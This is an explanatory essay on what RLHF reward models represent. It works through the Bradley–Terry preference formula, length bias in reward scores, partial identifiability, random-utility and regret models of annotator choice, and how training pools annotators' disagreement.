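# What learned reward models represent, and how that relates to the training that produced them

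## What a reward model is and what can be asked about it

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's responses. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system has judged which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They then use its scores to train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT. After a language model's initial training on text, developers now also refine it by training it to imitate example answers and by using reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reward models matter most when a program can't check the answers, because it is hard to write down exactly what people want from a response.

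Developers usually treat a reward model as a disposable step in training another model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) study reward models for their own sake and describe them as "the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems". Whether a reward model encodes human values or something narrower depends on what it represents.

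### How a reward model is made

Reward models are trained on preference data, which consists of prompts, pairs of responses, and annotators' choices between them. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on RLHF gives a typical example, in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and that choice becomes one training example.

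Many interfaces let annotators mark how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce these grades to which response the annotator preferred before training. Lambert points out that the "chosen" response was only judged better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. Annotators work from instructions that set out the developer's priorities and corner cases, so their choices don't only reflect personal taste.

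The network starts as a base model, a language model already trained to predict text. It processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that it normally uses to predict the next one. To turn it into a reward model, developers add a scalar head, a small layer that takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and response, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results to produce the score. Training on comparisons then adjusts the head and usually the rest of the network too, typically in a single pass over the data, since further passes tend to make the network memorise its examples. Because the head is small, almost all of the network's parameters already have values learned from predicting text when this training begins.

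To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that its chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined strength. If the strength is the exponential of the score, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B, given prompt x, is

P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

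where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Put differently, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the scores. Lambert calls this a useful approximation and not a law of nature. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose a reward model gives two responses scores of 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. If the annotator chooses that response, the loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If the annotator chooses the other one, the loss is about 1.31, and the gradient on the score gap is nearly three times as large and in the opposite direction. Over many similar pairs on which annotators split 73 to 27, these gradients cancel when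 the gap is 1.0, so the gap comes to match how often annotators choose each response.

Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted probability and the loss, so scores of 102.0 and 101.0 give the same results as 2.0 and 1.0. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself. This is a mild case of partial identifiability, which means that different reward functions fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited.

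### How the score shapes the policy

The policy is the language model that developers train to produce responses the reward model scores highly. If they simply maximised the score, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, the ideal result would be a model that gives only the single highest-scoring response. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, multiplied by a number β. The policy that does best on this combined objective has an exact form:

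π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y | x) and π₁(y | x) are the probabilities that the old and new policies give response y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to one. So the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

Suppose the old policy produced the response that scored 1.0 four times as often as the response that scored 2.0. With β = 1, the one-point gap multiplies the relative odds of the higher-scoring response by about 2.7, so the lower-scoring response is still more likely, by roughly 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, and the higher-scoring response becomes more likely, by about 1.8 to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the old policy as the prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

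*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states the same result for tasks with checkable answers, where only the source of r differs. The equation would hold just as well if r came from a table of random numbers. A score's role in training a policy cannot, then, establish what the score represents. (The formula also works in reverse, so that any two language models imply a reward.)

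We cannot infer a policy's goals, or whether it has any, from what its reward model represents. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) express a common view in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* when they write that reward "essentially defines the goal of interest in the task". That claim is about the task as its designer sets it up, and the trained policy may not have that goal, or any goal. The formula gives the frequency of each response under ideal training, but not the computation that produces it. One policy might give long answers because some internal state tracks the expected score, and another because training strengthened a habit of adding a closing paragraph, yet their outputs could match. Real training also only approximates the ideal.

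### Three questions about one tendency

Reward models often score longer answers higher. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted scores against length for 4,000 responses and found a strong correlation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. The short answer correctly describes chlorophyll fading and other pigments showing through. The long one has several paragraphs and bold type, and credits an "autumn hormone" that does not exist. FsfairX, a publicly available reward model, scored the long answer −3.0312 and the short one −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference gives the long answer only a 50.4% chance of being preferred, and the bold type may have contributed as much to the difference as the length.

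Some reward models do not show this tendency. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school arithmetic. Each model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). An older model picked the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated their data to remove a preference for verbosity, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded.

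Consider a reward model that does score longer answers higher. At least three different questions arise about it.

The representational question is what a reward model's scores and internal states stand for. A higher score might stand for length, the amount of information, the chance that an annotator would choose the answer, or nothing. The model's behaviour narrows the options somewhat. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), scores rise with length when the added text carries real information, but the rise flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, so the scores don't behave like a plain word count. However, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made answers wordier while trying to hold everything else constant, and found that reward models and language models acting as judges favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Both results would fit a score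 that tracks the appearance of information, or one that tracks a mixture of several things.

The historical question is which data, starting weights and optimisation made the reward model as it is. If it favours long answers, annotators may have chosen them more often, or the base model may have supplied part of the tendency. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such causes by counting features in 2,500 of the training comparisons behind four reward models. Where only one of two responses used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) examines single comparisons, using influence functions to estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more or less. The researchers planted length-biased comparisons in a training set of 15,000 by reversing annotators' choices, and the influence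 estimates identified the planted items better than the alternative methods did. The researchers knew which comparisons they had biased, but ordinary data has no label showing whether a long answer was chosen for its length or its quality.

The mechanism question is which parts of the trained network produce a given score. Fein and colleagues took the difference between the average final hidden states for padded and concise answers as a "length" direction. Removing that component from the hidden state before the head computed the score shrank the gap between padded and concise answers, and accuracy held up. Shinoda and colleagues found the individual neurons whose activity rose or fell most with length and with four other surface features, and held them at their median values. This reversed the order of the two autumn-leaf answers but did little in general, so neurons that track length need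 not be the ones that make long answers score highly. On test pairs where the shorter answer was better, FsfairX's accuracy went from 77.93% to 78.02%, while subtracting a penalty for length raised it to 85.12%.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Even if annotators chose longer answers more often, the network may have learned word count, detail, or a confident tone that goes with both. Removing a direction shows that scores depend on it, but the direction might represent length or thoroughness, since padded answers tend to differ from concise ones in both.

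Researchers use the word "causal" for both a model's training history and its internal mechanism, which can easily cause confusion. One person may attribute the high score for the autumn hormone to annotators who liked long answers, another may attribute it to a pattern of activity in the network, and both may be right. Shinoda and colleagues and Fein and colleagues use "causal intervention" to mean a change to the running network. Retraining the model on different comparisons would also be a causal experiment, but it would test the training history.

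### Three senses of "represent"

"Represent" has weaker and stronger senses. In the weakest sense, a model represents data if it fits them, as a line can represent a scatter of points. A reward model represents its preference data in this sense if it gives high probability to the choices annotators made, and the loss measures how well it does so. We can infer little from a good fit about what any particular state inside the network stands for.

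In a stronger sense of "represent", a score represents whatever it carries information about. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age because the two vary together in a lawful way. Similarly, a score carries information about length if knowing the score helps to predict the length, whether or not anyone intended that. But the score will also carry information about paragraph breaks and bold type, so this sense does not single out one thing that the score is about. It also leaves no room for error. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representation from information on this basis, since only a representation can be false.

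In the strongest sense, representing something means having content that can be wrong. A rock and a thermometer both carry information about temperature, because both warm up with the air around them. But the thermometer also has the function of representing temperature, so if it reads 30 degrees in a 20-degree room, its reading is wrong. Philosophers found it hard to explain this kind of error in terms of information alone. An essay on Minds Online recounts that the philosopher Fred Dretske's early theory allowed one state to represent another only if both states existed, which made misrepresentation impossible.

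Much of the dispute about reward models depends on this strongest sense, as the autumn-leaf answers show. If the score stands for helpfulness, FsfairX's ranking was wrong. If it stands for length, the ranking was correct. If it stands for what annotators would choose, whether the ranking was correct depends on the annotators. If the score stands for nothing, the ranking was neither right nor wrong, however bad its effect on a policy.

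Knowing what raises the score does not settle which of these holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* observes that a blow to the head might make someone think of a dog, but the thought would not be about the blow. Padding might likewise raise a score that is about something else. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two tests that Harding proposed in 2023: the network must use the state's information for its task, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting. The removal experiments are relevant to the first test. The paper rejects the second because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. A state that passes the first test may still misrepresent, since the paper objects only to using misrepresentation as a test.

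The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* distinguishes indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which directs. A high score from a reward model might have indicative content, such as "annotators would prefer this response", or imperative content, such as "produce more responses like this".

### The main views

The positions in the debate differ over the object of the score, over where its content comes from, and over how to find out.

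- On the most widely held view, a reward model estimates human preferences, with some error.
- A narrower view is that it summarises the judgements of the particular annotators who compared the responses, under the instructions they had.
- A deflationary view treats the score as a training signal that stands for nothing.
- Some philosophers hold that a state's content depends on what training selected it to do, while others look to a correspondence between the system's internal states and what they stand for.
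- Researchers disagree about how much of the learned reward comes from the preference data and how much from the base model.
- Some expect to predict a reward model's preferences from its data, some to understand it by inspecting the network alone, and others build reward models that write out the criteria behind their scores.

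## The view that a reward model estimates human preferences

Most researchers who train reward models treat the score as an estimate of how much people value a response, a quantity they take to exist before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this quantity as a utility, a number that nobody observes directly. In this account, annotators' choices are noisy evidence of the utility, and training fits a utility function to those choices.

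One example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. The prompt was a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. On the estimation view, the annotator already valued that answer more, and the choice is evidence of this.

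There is a good case for this view. It explains why a reward model can predict choices between responses that were not in its training data. It also explains how a reward model can be wrong. When a policy learns to produce responses that score highly but that people dislike, developers say that the reward model scored them incorrectly, which implies that there is a correct score.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the procedure differently. In its account, the analyst learns a proxy reward from people's judgements and then optimises it, and "the goal is not to rationalize observed behavior". The calculation is the same under either description, so the case for the estimation view depends on the theory of choice behind the formula.

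### The random-utility model

In a random-utility model, people act on the value of each option plus some noise. An annotator who compares responses A and B to prompt x chooses A if

u(x, A) + ε_A > u(x, B) + ε_B

where u is the utility and the ε terms are noise. This is the same as saying that the annotator chooses A if ε_B − ε_A is smaller than u(x, A) − u(x, B). The probability of choosing A therefore depends on how the difference in noise is distributed. If both noise terms are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and

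P(A over B) = σ(u(x, A) − u(x, B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with utility in place of the score. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula differently in 1959. Rodríguez explains that Luce started from the requirement that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what other options are available.

The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a practical statistical method. In Access Magazine, McFadden recalls looking for an "acid test" of whether the method could forecast demand for an entirely new form of transport. He tested it on BART, the rail system then under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Econlib reports that the official forecast was for 15% of travellers to use BART, while McFadden's model predicted 6.3% and the actual figure was 6.2%. The model had estimated what people valued from their existing choices, and those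 estimates accurately predicted demand for an option that nobody had yet used. Developers likewise rely on a reward model to score responses that no annotator has seen.

But a good fit alone doesn't show that utilities exist. McFadden noted in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that analysts can use, or misuse, this kind of formula without any theory of choice.

The formula also fits more than one explanation of the noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it by assuming that each annotator has a fixed bias towards or against each response, so the randomness comes from which annotator is given the comparison. A 73% choice rate might therefore mean that one person is unsure, or that 73% of people are sure of one answer and 27% are sure of the other.

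### When fitting recovers the utility

Fitting the formula recovers a utility only under certain conditions. First, a single stable utility must exist, and some patterns of choice fit no utility at all. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses, in which annotators prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. Under Bradley–Terry, each of these probabilities requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. But the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, and these add up to about 2.08. The best a reward model can do is give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for every pair. Such cycles can arise from one person choosing inconsistently or from pooling the choices of people who disagree.

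The noise also has to take the assumed form. Normally distributed noise gives a different model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The two models rank responses the same way but give different gaps between their scores. Suppose annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and C over D 99% of the time. With logistic noise, the gap between C and D is about 4.6 times the gap between A and B. With normal noise, it is about 3.8 times. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives Bradley–Terry from a more general probabilistic model, as a special case that holds only under specific distributional assumptions.

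The assumption that the noise terms are independent causes a further problem, which Rodríguez illustrates with a classic example about buses. Suppose half of all travellers take the train and the rest divide equally between a red bus and a blue bus. If the blue bus stops running, Luce's requirement implies that the train's share will rise to two-thirds, although most blue-bus riders would presumably take the red bus. Similarly, if two responses are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly every annotator will choose the correctly spelled one, even if they barely care about spelling. Under Bradley–Terry, this near-unanimity implies a large difference in utility.

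How well a reward model estimates preferences also depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible responses. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In typical preference data, each response appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for each. A reward model instead predicts scores from features that responses share. Sun and colleagues proved that if the true utility is a smooth enough function of a fixed embedding (a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and response), the estimated score differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows.

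Large score differences are much harder to estimate than small ones. Under one bound, the error in a score difference is the error in the choice probability divided by p(1 − p), where p is close to that probability. This multiplies the error by about 5 when p is 73% and by about 100 when p is 99%. A reward model may therefore estimate the difference between two good answers fairly well while the difference between a good answer and a terrible one remains very uncertain.

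Finally, the network must be able to distinguish the responses that people distinguish. In the example from Dong and colleagues, an embedding that keeps only one of two features makes the first and third responses look identical. The reward model must then predict 50% for that pair, although annotators choose the first response only a third of the time. Dong and colleagues divide the loss above the achievable minimum into a part due to what the embedding discards and a part due to preference cycles that no score can fit. In experiments on three preference datasets, this excess loss was often lowest for embeddings of intermediate size. A richer embedding that keeps all the information in a coarser one can reproduce any scores the coarser one allows, so the higher loss with larger embeddings must come from limited data or from restrictions on how the score is fitted.

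### What perfect data leave open

Suppose all these conditions hold and the data is unlimited. The score is still not unique. Take any reward function r and add an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The predicted choices stay the same because the added amount cancels:

σ(r′(x, A) − r′(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Adding c(x) to the reward also leaves the best policy under a KL penalty unchanged. It multiplies both exp(r/β), for every response, and the normalising term Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factors cancel.

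The converse also holds. If two reward functions predict the same choice probability for every pair of responses to a prompt, they must give the same score differences, because σ gives a different value for every difference. Their scores can therefore differ only by a constant for that prompt. Under Bradley–Terry, perfect comparisons within each prompt thus determine the utility up to one constant per prompt. Rafailov and colleagues group reward functions into classes on this basis.

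Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. If a reward model gives 3.0 to an explanation of why the sky is blue and 1.0 to some medical advice, the difference is not evidence that people value the explanation more. Annotators could fix the constants relative to one another by comparing responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for another reason: the two responses tend to be further apart in utility, which makes annotators' choices more reliable.

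The trained network still outputs a specific score, even though the comparison data determines only part of it. Liu and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify only the weights that affect score differences. Suppose one feature depends only on the topic of the prompt, so it has the same value for both responses in every pair. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two responses' features, so the weight on that feature keeps its starting value unless another term in the loss changes it. In this simple case, the constant added to the scores for each prompt comes entirely from the network's initial weights and does not reflect any preference about topics that annotators expressed.

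### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study partial identifiability for agents that act over many steps. They treat each kind of data as a function of the true reward, and each use of a reward function, such as finding the best policy, as a function of that reward function. Ambiguity about the true reward is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result.

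Several of the results involve potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The table shows what would remain undetermined even with unlimited data.

| Data source | What stays open |
|---|---|
| An expert's optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for steps that cannot happen |
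| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of all possible stretches | At least the scale and the rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order and the zero point |
| Choices between lotteries over whole episodes | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole episodes, and also the scale |

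The second row is consistent with the result about prompt constants because some of its comparisons are between a single step and no step, and these fix the zero point. Annotators who choose between two responses to one prompt never make such a comparison.

Noisy choices reveal more than noiseless ones if annotators make more mistakes when two options are close in value, because the rate of mistakes then shows how close the options are, while choices without mistakes show only their order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why this can matter. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. People who compare outcomes without noise will rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only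 if the prize is 11.

Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data, with noiseless comparisons the main exception, are enough to determine an optimal policy if the agent stays in the environment where it learned the reward. This guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. For rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour, they prove that the learned reward can take essentially any value wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions, assuming that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to. If the new environment contains very different situations, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies. A similar problem can arise when training pushes a language model towards responses unlike any that annotators compared.

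Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best if the policy can influence how many rewards it receives. Knox and colleagues describe a game in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't affect comparisons between stretches of equal length, because both totals rise by the same amount. But the agent now gains 1 point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. This problem doesn't arise when a policy receives one score for one response. If developers added up scores over a conversation whose length the policy could influence, an arbitrary constant could reward it for dragging the conversation out or cutting it short.

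### What people compare when they choose

All of this assumes that we know how a person's utility leads to a choice. When annotators compare stretches of behaviour, researchers usually assume that they prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far each stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results,

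regret = value of the starting state − (reward along the way + value of the final state)

where the value of a state is the total reward an agent can get from there by acting as well as possible. Suppose each step costs 1 point, and one agent takes two steps towards its goal while another takes two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2. The agent that moved towards the goal has a regret of 0, and the other has a regret of 4, because it wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

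Knox and colleagues tested which account fits people better by teaching participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move carried a small penalty. Participants then chose between pairs of short routes. After the researchers removed people who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The regret model predicted these choices with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability assigned to people's actual choices was about 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither account predicted individual choices well. With enough data, both led to nearly optimal policies in this game.

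Assuming the wrong account changes what the learned function means. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, consider what happens if people choose by regret while the developer assumes that they choose by total reward. The training procedure then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. For a reply y in a conversation x, it is

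A*(x, y) = Q*(x, y) − V*(x)

where Q* is the total value of giving that reply and continuing as well as possible, and V* is the total value of starting with the best reply. Since V* depends only on the conversation so far, Q* and A* differ by a prompt constant, and comparisons cannot separate them. The reward for the reply itself is a different matter. It leaves out the value of what comes later, which depends on the reply.

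Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form without naming a country. The reply "Which country?" provides no help by itself but may be the best way to start. Annotators would rank it low if they judged only the immediate help, but high if they judged by regret. If a reward model scores the reply highly, the score might be a poor estimate of immediate help or a good estimate of advantage, even though the network and its scores are the same in both cases.

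The 2023 paper finds that the mistake often does little damage. If the best action in every state has an advantage of exactly zero, treating advantage as reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Estimation errors can break this condition and give the agent an arbitrary tendency to end a task or keep it going. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that most preference training of language models treats each response as a single decision with nothing after it, which removes the difference between the accounts. The difference returns when annotators judge replies in the middle of a conversation or steps in a longer task.

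Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that developers can change how people choose. Showing participants each route's regret or total reward, or training them to use one of these measures, brought their choices close to what that measure predicts. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker, less consistent effect. Since the game's payoffs stayed the same, the same utility produced different preference data depending on the instructions. This supports the idea that a utility can be separate from the choices it produces, but only for a game whose payoffs the researchers had taught people. Annotators comparing explanations of why the sky is blue are not given payoffs.

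### Whether only the order matters

Sun and colleagues respond to these difficulties by arguing that a reward model meant to pick out good responses only needs order consistency, which means that the response with the higher true utility always gets the higher score. The model doesn't need to get choice probabilities right. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores is acceptable, so a developer could square every positive score and the same response would still come first. Sun and colleagues therefore propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, and using its output as the score. They tested this in more than 12,000 runs with six base models and found it a workable alternative to Bradley–Terry.

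If only the order of the scores matters, it makes no difference whether the noise is logistic or normal, since both imply that annotators usually choose the better response. Order is enough when a system generates several responses and shows the user the one with the highest score. But when a policy is trained with a KL penalty, the size of each gap also affects the result. Suppose three responses score 0, 1 and 2, and a transformation changes these to 0, 1 and 10. With β = 1, training on the original scores multiplies the odds of the top response over the middle one by about 2.7, while training on the transformed scores multiplies them by about 8,100.

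A correct order is also hard to guarantee when annotators make mistakes. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees closely enough with annotators will also tend to agree with the true order, but the result requires agreement on more than 85% of comparisons. In their worked examples, annotators choose the better response between 67% and 84% of the time. Even a model that ranked every pair correctly would agree with these annotators no more often than that, so the guarantee does not apply.

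### The view that survives

A weaker form of the estimation view holds. A reward model can represent a class of functions that all imply the same choices, and what that class measures depends on how annotators choose. If they choose by immediate value with logistic noise, a well-fitted score measures immediate value, up to a constant for each prompt, but the same score measures advantage if they choose by regret.

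We cannot determine from the choices alone which account is right. Suppose annotators value the opposite of what we think and tend to choose whatever they value less. This predicts the same data, because reversing the sign of the utility and the direction of choice cancels out. We reject this absurd proposal because of what we already know about people, not because of the data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses a more general 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that an algorithm that learns both a person's reward and their way of choosing from the same behaviour, and favours simple explanations, will always have degenerate solutions available. The paper adds that no realistic model of human choice will be entirely correct. The inferred reward must match people's real preferences if developers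 want to know what people value, but not if they only want to imitate good behaviour.

On this view, examining a reward model's network and preference data isn't enough to tell us what it represents. We also need to know some of the model's history, specifically how the annotators made their choices, including what they were asked and whether they considered what would come next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train an AI system. They suggest treating annotators' choices as survey responses instead of direct observations of a stable preference.

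## The view that a reward model summarises its annotators' judgements

If annotators' choices are survey responses, a reward model may resemble an opinion poll. On this narrower view, its scores summarise how a particular group of people answered under particular instructions, after training pooled their answers by a particular rule. The scores can imply preferences that nobody holds. They may also change when a developer recruits different people, rewrites the instructions or selects different responses for comparison, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

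### How training pools disagreement

Most preference data comes from many people, and the reward model receives no information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Other examples are the criterion an annotator had in mind and lapses of attention. The paper describes an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their choices lowers the scores of answers that mention the grant, although low-income students rely on that information.

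A reward model must learn a single score for each response, even when its annotators disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank responses by their Borda count. In an election, a candidate's Borda count goes up by one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For a reward model, a response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response.

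The proof depends on a property of the Bradley–Terry loss. When the loss is as small as possible, the wins that the scores predict for each response a add up to the wins it actually gets:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a over b)

Both sums run over all the other responses b to the same prompt. A response with a higher score than another has a larger sum on the left, so it must also have a larger sum on the right. The sum on the right is the Borda count, apart from a constant factor. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a network that can give each response any score.

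Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer the response in each row to the response in each column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Solving the equation above gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the reward model predicts that only 42% of annotators will choose A over B.

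This outcome depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If C were left out, A would score higher than B. A would also come first if the developer collected more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of any other pair. Annotators can also change the outcome. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count can give people an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

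A Borda count also differs from the average value that people place on a response. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of value from reading about the Pell Grant, and the other 20%, who have low incomes, gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 1.2 units, but an answer that mentions it loses 80% of its comparisons with an answer that doesn't. If the low-income students gained only 1 unit, mentioning the grant would produce an average loss of 0.6 units, yet the comparison results would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, for this reason, no method can always rank responses by their average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

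The two rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to the value of every response, which is close to what the random-utility model assumes. A summary of annotators' choices can then also estimate what they value on average. This condition fails in the Pell Grant example because income affects the value of some answers much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving less weight to strong feelings may be good or bad, since a rule that gave them full weight might favour a small group with extreme preferences.

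### When no score fits the pooled choices

Pooling can produce a preference cycle even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, which is the three-response cycle from Dong and colleagues. All three responses have the same Borda count, so they get the same score even though every annotator has a clear ranking.

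The two parts into which Dong and colleagues divide the excess loss have an exact form. Let p be the share of annotators who choose one response over another, and let s be the share that the scores predict. Let q be the average of p over all the pairs that look the same once the network has reduced each response to an embedding. Then

excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ q) + average of KL(q ‖ s)

The first term measures the information that the embedding discards, and the second measures how badly the scores fit what remains.

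In the three-response cycle, an embedding that distinguishes all the responses discards no information. The best available scores still have an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison, all of it due to the cycle. If the embedding cannot distinguish A from C, the average q becomes 50% for every pair, which equal scores fit perfectly. The excess loss is still about 0.057, but all of it now counts as discarded information, even though the annotators disagree as much as before.

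Dong and colleagues measured both parts of the loss on people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi types, and judgements of chatbot dialogues, using embeddings from small pretrained sentence encoders. As the embeddings grew, the loss from discarded information fell and the loss from disagreement rose. How much of a reward model's error comes from disagreement therefore depends on what the network can distinguish, as well as on the annotators. The experiments did not use full-sized reward models, and people may disagree more about jokes and sushi than about which of two explanations is clearer.

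### What annotators are there to do

A reward model can summarise annotators' choices accurately and still be wrong about what the developer wanted to know. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's judgements to cases the developer has no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their decision counts because they represent the public, whether or not it matches any independent standard. Each role implies a different standard for judging the reward model.

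| Role of annotators | A score is wrong if it departs from | Disagreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the developer would have judged | Noise |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Noise, if annotators tend to be right |
| Evidence about a community | The range of opinion in that community | Part of what the developer wants to measure |
| Authority | What a representative group decided | A conflict that needs a fair procedure |

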